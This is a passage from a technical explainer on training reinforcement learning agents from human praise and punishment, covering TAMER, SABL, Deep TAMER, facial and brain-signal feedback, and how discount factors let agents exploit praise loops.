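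A wide window is more likely to contain the action the trainer meant, but it also gives credit to more actions they didn't mean. If an agent acted at Mountain Car's pace, a window of 0.2 to 4 seconds would cover parts of 26 steps, each getting at most 4% of the credit. The algorithm would need many judgements to separate the good actions from those just before and after them.

COACH's robot instead used a fixed delay, attaching each judgement to the action six steps, or 0.198 seconds, earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues put typical delays at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so this was at the short end. To compensate, they let each judgement also affect earlier actions, with a weight that shrank at every step back. For the +1 and −1 buttons, the weight was multiplied by 0.95 at each step, so it halved in about 0.45 seconds. For the +4 button, the multiplier was 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier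 still had about 70% of the weight of the latest one considered. The trainer could use +4 to reward a whole sequence, such as finding the cylinder, turning towards it and stopping beside it.

All these delays are assumptions, not measurements of the trainers who took part. None of them gives any credit to actions that come after the judgement, so if a trainer presses the key in anticipation, the algorithm will credit whatever the agent was doing beforehand. The warning in the Mountain Car instructions therefore matters as much as the formula.

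### What silence can mean

Suppose the agent in the corridor steps left at B and the trainer does nothing. The trainer may think the step was acceptable, may be withholding praise because it was wrong, or may have looked away. They may also have stopped training the agent some time ago because they thought it was good enough.

TAMER makes no update when there is no feedback, because Knox and Stone thought the trainer might be inattentive or already satisfied. An algorithm can instead record silence as a score of zero, which is how Loftin and colleagues describe Cobot's approach. But this dilutes earlier praise. If praise counts as 1, and a trainer praises an action once and then says nothing the next nine times the agent takes it, the action's average score falls from 1 to 0.1, even if the trainer was happy with it every time.

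Researchers can also tell trainers in advance how the agent will interpret silence. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Cederborg and colleagues told some trainers that silence would count as approval and others that it would count as disapproval. To perform well, the agent had to interpret silence differently for each group. This approach is easy when the designer can brief every trainer, but people using a household robot may never read the instructions.

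### Inferring the trainer's habit

Without such instructions, trainers follow their own habits. In two online studies, Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase away rats that came from different sides of the screen. They classified each training session by whether the person responded to more than half of the dog's correct moves and whether they responded to more than half of its incorrect ones. They also ran the task on Mechanical Turk with the learner drawn as a dog, robot, snake or arrow.

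| What the trainer usually responded to | Volunteers' sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect moves | 93 | 446 |
| Correct moves only | 125 | 59 |
| Incorrect moves only | 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 10 |

The difference probably comes from who took part. The researchers recruited many volunteers from dog-training groups, where a common method is to reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. The learner's appearance had no significant effect. In both groups, hardly anyone punished mistakes while staying silent about correct moves, so silence was much more likely to mean disapproval than approval.

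Loftin and colleagues built this into an algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). It assumes the trainer first decides whether the action was right, and makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. If they think it was right, they stay silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise praise it. If they think it was wrong, they stay silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise punish it.

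| Response | Probability if the action was right | Probability if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^+)$ | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^+)$ |
| Punishment | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^-)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^-)$ |
| Silence | $(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$ | $\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$ |

For example, take a trainer who is mistaken a tenth of the time ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), praises nearly everything they like ($\mu^+ = 0.1$) and rarely punishes ($\mu^- = 0.9$). They stay silent after 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. If an action was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, silence lowers the probability that it was right to 0.18, while praise would have raised it to 0.9. Silence from this trainer is nearly as informative as a judgement. If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so it gives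 no information about the action. SABL then learns only from praise and punishment, which it treats as labels in the same way as Advise does.

SABL needs to know $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ in advance. An extended version, I-SABL, infers them. Once praise and punishment have made the right action clear in some situations, the algorithm can check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions there. It weighs all possible values of $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ by how well they fit the record, and in each situation chooses the action $a$ with the highest

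$$\alpha\,(n_a^{\text{praise}} - n_a^{\text{punish}}) + \beta\, n_a^{\text{silence}}$$

where each $n_a$ counts how often that response followed the action. The weight $\alpha$ is positive if the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight $\beta$ is negative for someone who mostly praises and positive for someone who mostly punishes.

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two algorithms that averaged numerical scores, one ignoring silence and one counting it as zero. The dog learned the correct response to all twelve rat positions in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with the algorithm that ignored silence and 19% with the one that counted it as zero. But SABL used equal values of $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, so it ignored silence too. The result supports treating judgements as labels, but the study didn't test whether interpreting silence helps.

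The second study did test that by comparing I-SABL with SABL. I-SABL learned every response in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two were about equally fast until three-quarters of the responses were correct, as one would expect if I-SABL first has to learn the trainer's habit. However, only 26 people completed any training, and most participants had experience with dogs, which made them more likely to stay silent after mistakes. I-SABL's advantage would probably be smaller with trainers like those on Mechanical Turk. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues found in simulations that this advantage grew as $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ moved apart, though the simulated trainers followed SABL's model exactly.

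Both algorithms assume that the trainer's habit stays the same. This was mostly true in these short sessions, and in the first study trainers kept to one habit throughout 85% of sessions. But in longer training, people may stop praising an agent because it has learned. If I-SABL has inferred that the trainer praises what they like, it will treat the silence as disapproval and may abandon the right action. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) uses a later variant that makes the probabilities of praise, punishment and silence depend on the action's advantage instead of on whether it was right or wrong.

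### Signals from faces and brains

People also react to an agent without pressing anything. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) distinguish implicit feedback, such as facial expressions and tone of voice, from intrinsic feedback, which comes from biological signals such as brain activity. Either could provide judgements from someone who is busy, and brain signals could also provide them from someone who cannot speak or move.

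Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that faces are hard to interpret, because a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and people may react before an event as well as after it. To collect examples with known meanings, they filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, but the researchers did not tell them that their reactions might be used to teach an agent. A neural network then learned to predict the taxi's points from a short video of the viewer around each event.

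In live sessions with ten new viewers, the taxi used their reactions to work out which objects were worth hitting. It scored better than a randomly acting taxi in nine sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that led to the best behaviour. This was an easy test, since the taxi only had to rank three kinds of object. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could use the same technique to read people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent.

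Brain signals have more predictable timing. When someone notices an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up an *error-related potential*, which Poole and Lee describe as a dip 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event followed by a peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Kim, Shin and Lee used these signals to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025). A program estimated the probability that each recording showed an error response, and the arm received one minus that probability as part of its reward. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 54% when trained with a detailed hand-written reward and 0% with a reward that covered only success and collisions.

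However, Kim and colleagues used recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes in an earlier experiment, so nobody was watching this arm. Their program classified most people's recordings with 70% to 90% accuracy. The result therefore shows that an agent can learn from a signal that noisy, but not that viewers would notice this arm's mistakes. The formula also treats the absence of an error response as approval, so in principle an arm that hovered harmlessly could collect reward at every step (a positive circuit). *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also found that such signals sped up learning, for a simulated arm with seven joints reaching around obstacles, although the success rate depended on their weight in the reward.

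Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used near-infrared light to measure a slower signal, changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. They used recordings of 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot arm to train a program to predict, from four seconds of signal, whether the robot's action was good. The program's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect prediction, was between 0.67 and 0.72.

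Santaniello and colleagues found that learning improved clearly when these predictions adjusted the robot's action values, but hardly at all when they adjusted its reward. Kim and colleagues did improve learning through the reward, perhaps because their comparison agent almost never succeeded without help, whereas Santaniello and colleagues had chosen a learning algorithm already known to work on their task. When they deliberately corrupted the predictions, the improvement shrank, which suggests that it came from the brain signal. But they trained the program on labels that recorded whether each action was good according to a near-optimal policy, and they assumed that the person watching would agree. If someone wanted the robot to move differently, the program would have learned to treat their approval as a sign of a mistake.

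## Fitting a model of the trainer's judgements

Once the algorithm has attached judgements to actions, it can learn to predict how the trainer would judge other actions. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) does this with a model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, that takes a state and an action and returns a predicted judgement. It fits the model by ordinary supervised learning, using each judged action as an example and the judgement as the correct answer. The agent never learns from a game score or any other task reward, so Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, classes TAMER with methods that replace the task reward instead of adding to it.

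### The TAMER loop

The designer first chooses a list of features, which are numbers describing an action and the state it is taken in. In its simplest form, the model multiplies each feature $f_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\hat{H}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s,a)$$

The weights start at zero. At every time step, the algorithm that Knox and Stone published in 2009 then does the following:

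1. Read $h$, the trainer's feedback since the previous step.
2. If $h$ is not zero, calculate the error, $h - \hat{H}(s,a)$, for the action the agent has just taken.
3. Correct every weight by adding $\alpha \times \text{error} \times f_i$, where $\alpha$ is a small number called the step size.
4. Observe the new state.
5. Predict the judgement for each available action and choose the action with the highest prediction.
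6. Store that action's features, take the action and wait for the next step.

If the steps are too short for the trainer to judge individually, lines 2 and 3 of the algorithm use a sum of the features of recent steps, with each step's features weighted by that step's credit.

Suppose an action has a single feature with the value 1, the model predicts 0.2, and the trainer says "good", which counts as 1. The error is 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.08, so the model will predict 0.28 next time. Another "good" raises the prediction by 0.072, to 0.352, and after ten in total it is about 0.72. When the prediction is already positive, a "bad", which counts as −1, changes it more than a "good" does. At 0.28, the error is −1.28, and the prediction falls to 0.152.

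Each new judgement in this example also reduces the influence of all earlier ones by a tenth. Knox and Stone wanted recent judgements to count more because they expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved.

With several features, one judgement changes the predictions for many actions. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) used 22 features for Tetris, including the heights of the ten columns, the tallest column's height, the nine differences between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). The model's inputs are the changes in these features when a piece lands. Suppose the first piece creates one hole and raises the tallest column by two rows, and the trainer says "bad". Considering only these two features, the weight for holes becomes −0.1 and the weight for height becomes −0.2. The model now predicts disapproval for any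 placement that makes a hole or a taller stack, even on boards the trainer has never seen. If the trainer objected only to the hole, the update has lowered the weight for height twice as much as the weight for holes, and it will take more judgements to correct this.

### Silence, exploration and the order of predictions

TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent, so silence doesn't weaken the effect of earlier praise. In Tetris, most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further, and their agents kept what they had learned.

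TAMER always takes the action with the highest prediction, but punishment makes it try other actions, as the advice to the Tetris trainers assumed. In the corridor, suppose the model predicts 0.28 for stepping left and 0.1 for stepping right, with a separate feature for each. The agent goes left. One "bad" lowers that prediction to 0.152 and a second lowers it to 0.037, so the agent then goes right. Knox and Stone found that this was enough exploration for both of their tasks, but they note that it isn't enough if there are actions the trainer doesn't know about or can't evaluate. For instance, a trainer who is happy with a mediocre route has no reason to punish it, so the agent won't look for a better one.

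Neither prediction in the corridor is close to the +1 or −1 that the trainer actually gives. This doesn't matter as long as the model puts the actions in the right order in each state:

$$\hat{H}(s,a_1) > \hat{H}(s,a_2) \iff H(s,a_1) > H(s,a_2)$$

$H$ is the judgement the trainer would really give. With a small step size and a short session, the predictions may never reach the true values. Even sincere feedback can disrupt the order, as a single press did for the robot with the pink ball.

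### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained the Tetris agent, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with no background in computer science. Each did two practice runs before the run used for the results. By the third game of that run, their agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this average with published results for agents that learned from the game alone.

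| Method | Lines in game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy policy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The last two methods search for a good policy directly, without predicting rewards or values. The cross-entropy search learned nothing in its first 100 games and the genetic algorithm nothing in its first 500, but both later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Human judgements therefore helped the agent improve much sooner, but its best performance was much lower. Knox and Stone suspect that the fixed step size limited the agent's performance. They also suggest that a weighted sum of 22 features may be enough to describe an excellent policy but not to predict a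 trainer's judgements accurately.

The averages are rough because a single game, in which one trainer's agent cleared 809 lines, adds about 90 lines to an average over nine trainers. But the gap in the third game is too large for one such score to explain, because most of the other methods had not begun to learn by then.

The results were closer in Mountain Car. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learned from a reward of −1 per time step. They tuned one version to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents reached the top faster than the 3-episode version throughout. They were also faster than the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and about equal to it afterwards.

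Results varied with the trainer. Agents trained by the best five people beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. Knox and Stone picked these groups by their results, which exaggerates the gap between trainers because some of it will have been luck. Programming knowledge doesn't explain the gap, because the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

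Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, later ran TAMER on a far larger scale, with 561 people training an agent to play a version of *Super Mario*. They studied whether a program could predict the trainers' key presses from their faces. The predictions were more accurate when the researchers had asked trainers to use facial expressions and when trainers were competing. In a simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted judgements alone.

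### Deep TAMER: learning from the screen

Tetris researchers had already worked out which features of the board matter, but nobody has done this for most images. In the Atari game *Bowling*, Warnell and colleagues gave the agent the two latest screens in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. The brightness of a single pixel is little evidence of whether a move is good, so a weighted sum of pixels is a poor model of the trainer. Deep TAMER uses a deep neural network instead.

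The network learns by reducing a weighted squared loss. For a judgement $h$ and a step it might refer to, the loss is

$$\ell = w\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

where $w$ is the step's credit. If the network predicts 0.2 and the trainer says "good", the squared error is 0.64, and the credit determines how much it counts. *Bowling* ran at about 20 steps per second, so the window of 0.2 to 4 seconds covered 76 steps, each with a credit of about 0.013. Trainers gave a judgement roughly every 25 steps. A typical step therefore fell within the windows of about three judgements, and the network had to find a compromise between them.

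A session produces only about 1,000 judgements, very few for teaching a network to interpret images. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the image-processing part beforehand, without a trainer. They collected screens from a program that played at random and used them to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. They kept the encoder, the half that compresses the image, and fixed its 76,035 parameters. The judgements then only had to train a small network that took the code as input and had two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four possible actions.

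Deep TAMER also uses each judgement many times. It stores every judgement, with the steps it might refer to, in a feedback replay buffer. The network learns from a new judgement as soon as it arrives, so the trainer can see an effect. Every ten steps, the network also learns from a random sample of the buffer. In 100 steps, it makes about four updates from new judgements and ten from stored ones.

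The buffer never discards anything, so a judgement from the first minute can still influence the network in the last, whereas the original TAMER favoured recent judgements. This probably matters little in a 15-minute session on a simple game, but it would matter more if the trainer's standards rose over hours or days.

### The *Bowling* result

Nine people trained agents with Deep TAMER. Each played two games of *Bowling*, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes. Five people did the same with the original TAMER, using the same screens.

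After seven minutes of training, the Deep TAMER agents' average score was higher than the trainers' average. After 15 minutes, it was higher than a professional game tester's score, which was about 150 according to *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020). The maximum is 270. Each of the nine agents at least matched its trainer, and six did better. The original TAMER learned no useful policy, and neither did two deep reinforcement learning algorithms given the same 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues report that several such algorithms scored only 35 to 70 after days of training.

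Beating the trainers was not very hard, since their scores came from two games each. The comparison with the professional tester is more impressive. The 15 minutes do not include the time spent training the encoder. Deep TAMER differed from TAMER in its network, encoder and buffer, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

Agents trained without human feedback no longer do badly at *Bowling*. *Agent57* (2020) reports scores of 251 for its own agent and 260 for another, MuZero, compared with 161 for an average human. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), an agent scored 262 after 200 million frames of play. An agent can therefore score highly without a human trainer, but a trainer still greatly reduces the practice needed. Fifteen minutes of training at 20 steps per second is only 18,000 steps.

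### What later deep versions changed

Deep TAMER chooses an action by comparing its predictions for every possible action, which is impossible when there are infinitely many, as with steering angles. *CREW* (2024), a platform for studying people and AI systems working together, solves this by adding a second network that learns to produce the action the judgement model rates highest. Fifty people used this version to train agents for five minutes in *Bowling* and ten minutes in each of two maze games, one about finding treasure and the other about catching a hiding opponent.

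Other versions changed what the trainer can say. In FRESH, by Xiao and colleagues, people judge recordings of the agent's play instead of live play, so reaction time is not a problem. They mark actions as good or bad, and can also judge the state itself, answer "cannot tell" or skip the rest of a recording. Because a neural network produces an answer for any screen, including screens unlike those the trainer has judged, FRESH trains several sets of output layers on different samples of the labels. It adds a bonus to the game's own reward only when their predictions agree closely enough. FRESH scored about 180 in *Bowling*.

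In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021), a trainer who judges an action "bad" can also name a better action, or a state in which the same action would have been right. The model then learns from two examples instead of one. This sped up early learning on three simulated tasks, though the advantage shrank as all the agents approached the best possible score. The trainer was a program that could already do each task, so the experiment didn't test whether people can come up with such explanations quickly enough. Unlike plain judgements, these explanations also require the trainer to know what the agent should have done.

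*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) addresses the case where the trainer stops giving judgements before the agent has finished learning. The agent trains one network on the judgements and another on the task reward, and gradually stops relying on the judgements. In maze and taxi games with a simulated trainer who responded late, missed some actions and eventually stopped, it outperformed agents that used only one of the two sources.

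The learned model can also take over from the trainer. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), people rated an agent continuously by moving a mouse over a scale from bad to good. The algorithm shifted the ratings by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the task reward. Meanwhile, a network learned to predict the ratings, and when the person stopped after ten minutes, it supplied them for another ten minutes of training. GUIDE uses the predictions as rewards and plans ahead, whereas TAMER chooses actions by their predicted judgement.

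Fifty people with no previous experience of the tasks trained agents with GUIDE. GUIDE did about as well as the continuous version of Deep TAMER in *Bowling*, but its success rate in the maze games was up to 40 percentage points higher. GUIDE also learned from the task reward and considered later rewards, which Deep TAMER did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rating scale. The 15 people who had done best in tests of skills such as mentally rotating shapes trained better agents than the group as a whole. Zhang and colleagues report that test results and agent performance were significantly correlated, but the coefficient they print, 7.522, must be an error because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

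### From ratings to comparisons

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used the same 50 people's ratings to examine what happens after the trainer leaves. They found nearly identical clips of behaviour, at least 100 steps apart, to which the same person had given very different ratings. They attribute this to changing standards. For example, suppose a trainer at first gives 0.6 to an agent that enters a new room and 0.2 to one that stands still, and later gives 0.1 and −0.3 for the same behaviour. The trainer preferred entering the room both times, but a model fitted to the raw numbers has to predict values between the earlier and later ratings.

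Pref-GUIDE therefore turns ratings into comparisons. It takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and compares each with every other, which gives 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the range, it counts them as equal. It then fits a reward model $r$ so that the probability of the trainer preferring clip A to clip B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

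With ratings from the 15 people who had done best in the tests, this improved on GUIDE in all three games. With ratings from all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. Ji and Chen then had the 50 people's reward models vote on each pair and trained a new model on the combined votes. This version performed best overall, and in both maze games it beat a reward that experts had designed by hand.

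Inconsistent ratings can result from lapses of attention as well as from changing standards. But performance fell when Ji and Chen compared ratings from the whole session instead of from five-second windows, which suggests that ratings given close together are easier to compare.

### Judging models in 2025 and 2026

People still judge robots directly when the robot's behaviour is meant to please people. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses human feedback to improve a robot's gestures. Researchers are also building reward models meant to work across many robots and tasks, so that each doesn't need a new model. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for models that evaluate robot behaviour, cites two from the same year. RoboReward is based on models that process images and text, and Robometer learns from comparisons between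 runs.

Models that score each step, such as a line of a calculation, also help to train large language models. They usually need labels for the individual steps, which are slow to collect. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a method that needs no step labels. An ordinary reward model learns to score only complete answers, so its output partway through an answer means little. The new method trains it to predict, after every word or part of a word, the score that the finished answer will receive. A sudden drop in the prediction can then reveal a bad step. The model achieved an average F1 score of 44.9% on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution. It learns to predict where a step will lead from judgements of finished answers, whereas TAMER relies on the trainer to consider where an action will lead.

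## Choosing how far ahead the agent plans, and whether to add a task reward

A TAMER agent considers only the next judgement, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. An agent can instead treat the model's predicted judgements as rewards and choose the action that leads to the largest discounted total.

A trainer can give less feedback if the agent plans ahead. Suppose the trainer in the corridor says "good" only when the agent reaches G, so the model predicts 1 for that step and 0 for every other. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ learns to step right at C but has no reason to prefer either direction at A or B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same judgement gives stepping right a value of 1 at C, 0.9 at B and 0.81 at A, so the agent can reach G from any cell.

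Researchers who trained agents with human judgements mostly kept the discount factor low. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that designers of hand-written rewards rarely go below 0.9, whereas Cobot used 0.7 and Sophie 0.75. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value. Knox and Stone, who were the first to notice this pattern, think low discount factors worked better because people give more praise than an agent that looks far ahead can cope with.

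### How praise can stop an agent from finishing

Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left. TAMER would learn to walk straight to G. But an agent at C can follow a positive circuit, stepping left and then right again to return to C with a net reward of −0.5 + 1 = +0.5.

Finishing from C earns 1. Turning back once and then finishing earns −0.5 for the step left, $\gamma$ for the step back to C and $\gamma^2$ for the step into G. Turning back therefore pays more when

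$$-0.5 + \gamma + \gamma^2 > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma + \gamma^2 > 1.5$$

The two choices are equal at $\gamma = (\sqrt{7} - 1)/2 \approx 0.823$. Above that, the agent turns back, faces the same choice when it returns to C, and turns back again. The value $V$ of doing this forever satisfies $V = -0.5 + \gamma + \gamma^2 V$, so

$$V = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

| Discount factor | Finishing from C | Turning back forever |
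|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.62 |
| 1 | 1 | no upper limit |

Extra praise for reaching G doesn't work well. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for the last step would have to exceed 24.62, and at $\gamma = 1$ no reward would be large enough. Harsher punishment works better. If each step left gets $-1$ instead of $-0.5$, turning back never yields a higher return than finishing. But the trainer then has to punish wrong steps as strongly as they praise right ones, and in a larger task they have to do so around every possible loop.

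Trainers usually give more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 27 people who had trained TAMER to play Tetris and 19 who had trained it on Mountain Car. Of the 46, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers praised more than they punished even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

### Discounting in tasks that end at the goal

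Knox and Stone tested the idea in two experiments, first published in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In the first, they used the judgement model of each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers as a fixed reward function. A version of Sarsa(λ) learned from each function for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors. Each episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models produced a car that never reached the top, the worst possible result. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of them did. Yet for every model, the car collected more predicted praise per episode at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars, and each was repeating a circuit.

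These people had trained an agent that considered only the next judgement, and might have judged a far-sighted one differently. In the second experiment, each person therefore trained an agent that already used the discount factor being tested. The agent was a robot frog in a maze of 30 cells, which had to find water 19 steps away. It moved every 0.8 seconds. Its algorithm, VI-TAMER, learned a model of the judgements as TAMER does, and about 40 times per step it updated the value of every cell:

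$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\hat{H}(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the cell that action $a$ leads to. The maze was small and there were many updates, so the frog's behaviour was always close to the best possible for the current model. Any failure therefore came from the goal it was pursuing, not from poor planning.

Knox and Stone recruited people on Mechanical Turk and analysed 42 sessions, which ended after the frog reached the water five times or took 300 steps. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Agents with $\gamma = 0$ reached the water all five times significantly more often than those with $\gamma = 0.9$ (p = 0.03) or $\gamma = 1$ (p = 0.0006), but the difference from $\gamma = 0.7$ was not significant. In every group, the trainers whose agents never reached the water gave a higher ratio of praise to punishment than all the others.

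The trainers did adapt to some extent. With $\gamma = 0$, all of them gave more praise than punishment, while with $\gamma = 0.99$ or 1 most gave more punishment. One person in the $\gamma = 0.9$ group remarked that only the punishment key had any effect. But this was rarely enough. When Knox and Stone searched the 42 learned models for loops, they found at least one positive circuit in 35 of them, including half of those from people who had mostly punished. (*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, a later paper by the same researchers, puts the share at 66.7% instead of 83.3%. This is probably a slip, because 66.7% is the share of trainers who gave more praise than punishment.)

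### Sending the agent back to the start

A positive circuit attracts the agent because reaching the goal ends the supply of praise. Knox and Stone removed this disadvantage by returning the frog to the start whenever it reached the water. The algorithm treated the return as an ordinary move with more rewards to follow. Researchers call such a task *continuing*, as opposed to *episodic*.

In the corridor, an agent that returns to A whenever it reaches G can earn +1 on every step by always going right. Going back and forth between B and C averages only 0.25 per step, so walking to the goal is better at any discount factor below 1. General praise also no longer affects how the policies rank, because adding the same amount $c$ to every judgement adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy.

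Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 people. Success no longer depended on the discount factor as long as it was below 1, and the group with $\gamma = 0.99$ had the highest success rate. They describe this as the first time an agent with such a long horizon had learned successfully from live human judgements.

They then checked whether planning ahead had taught the frogs more than a route, using only frogs that had learned to reach the water reliably. In the first test, they started each frog in turn from ten different cells off the shortest path. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of 19 frogs reached the water from all ten. In the second, they blocked the shortest path two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 frogs with $\gamma = 0.99$ found another way round, compared with one of 14 with $\gamma = 0.9$, one of 12 with $\gamma = 1$ and none with discount factors below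 0.9. The second test is more convincing, because the results of the first may partly reflect how much each group explored the off-path cells during training.

### Uneven updates and a pit

VI-TAMER could update every cell many times per step only because the maze was tiny. In larger tasks, agents mostly update states near their current one. To test whether this matters, Knox and Stone built a version that updated values only along imagined paths of up to 40 steps from the frog's current cell. Fifty-nine people trained frogs with $\gamma = 0.99$.

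The problem returned, even in the continuing task. The median number of steps before a frog first reached the water was 70 with even updates and 250 with uneven updates. Knox and Stone think praise is again responsible. Every value starts at zero, and because most judgements are positive, the values of cells near the frog rise as the algorithm updates them. Distant cells stay at zero and look worse, so the frog stays where it is and never gets near the water, where the trainer could have praised its progress. Starting with higher values would encourage exploration, but the frog would spend a long time ignoring its trainer.

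With uneven updates, making the task continuing rather than episodic did not significantly improve performance in the maze. It did help in Mountain Car, where the car reached the top up to 153 steps sooner. The best discount factor in Mountain Car was 0.7, but it was not significantly better than 0, and performance fell steadily at higher values.

In the episodic maze, a trainer could reliably get the frog to the water by punishing everything it did, because reaching the water ended the episode and so the punishment. Knox and Stone ruled out this strategy in a final experiment by adding a pit that also ended the episode and was closer to the start than the water. A frog that receives only punishment then does best by jumping into the pit.

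The continuing task with even updates again gave the best results. In the episodic task, though, frogs with uneven updates reached the water ten times more often than those with even updates (p = 0.04), probably because they were worse at finding the positive circuits that kept the others from the water.

Knox and Stone recommend considering only the next judgement in present-day applications, and leaving longer horizons to research. Their maze had 30 cells and their trainers had a few minutes, so the exact discount factors will not carry over to other tasks. The mechanism should still apply, because it requires only a loop along which the trainer praises more than they punish.

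### Four ways to add a task reward

Some tasks already have a reward, such as a game score, which the agent can use alongside the judgements. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) uses chess to compare the two. A reward for winning defines the aim exactly, but it arrives only at the end of the game and doesn't show which moves were good. A trainer can comment on every move, but makes mistakes and gets bored. Knox and Stone trained a TAMER agent first, then used its model to guide a second agent. They hoped to combine TAMER's fast start with the better final performance of agents that learn from the task reward.

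They tried eight ways to combine the judgements with a task reward, an approach they called TAMER+RL, and four worked well. In the formulas below, $R$ is the task reward, $Q$ is the action value learned from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the judgements.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learns from $R(s,a) + \beta \hat{H}(s,a)$ |
| Q augmentation | Uses $Q(s,a) + \beta \hat{H}(s,a)$ both to choose actions and to update $Q$ |
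| Action biasing | Uses $Q(s,a) + \beta \hat{H}(s,a)$ only to choose actions |
| Control sharing | Takes TAMER's preferred action with probability $\beta$, and otherwise chooses as usual |

In all of these except Q augmentation, $\beta$ shrinks over time. In the 2010 experiments it fell by 2% after every episode, so it halved in about 34 episodes. The judgements therefore guide the agent's early exploration, and the task reward alone determines what it finally learns.

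Adding the judgements to the reward brings back positive circuits if $\beta$ is too large. In the corridor, suppose the task reward is −1 per step and there is no discounting. Stepping left from C and back loses 2 in task reward and gains $0.5\beta$ from the trainer's judgements, so the loop's total reward is positive when $\beta$ is above 4. Action biasing also makes the agent favour praised actions, but $Q$ is still learned from the task reward alone.

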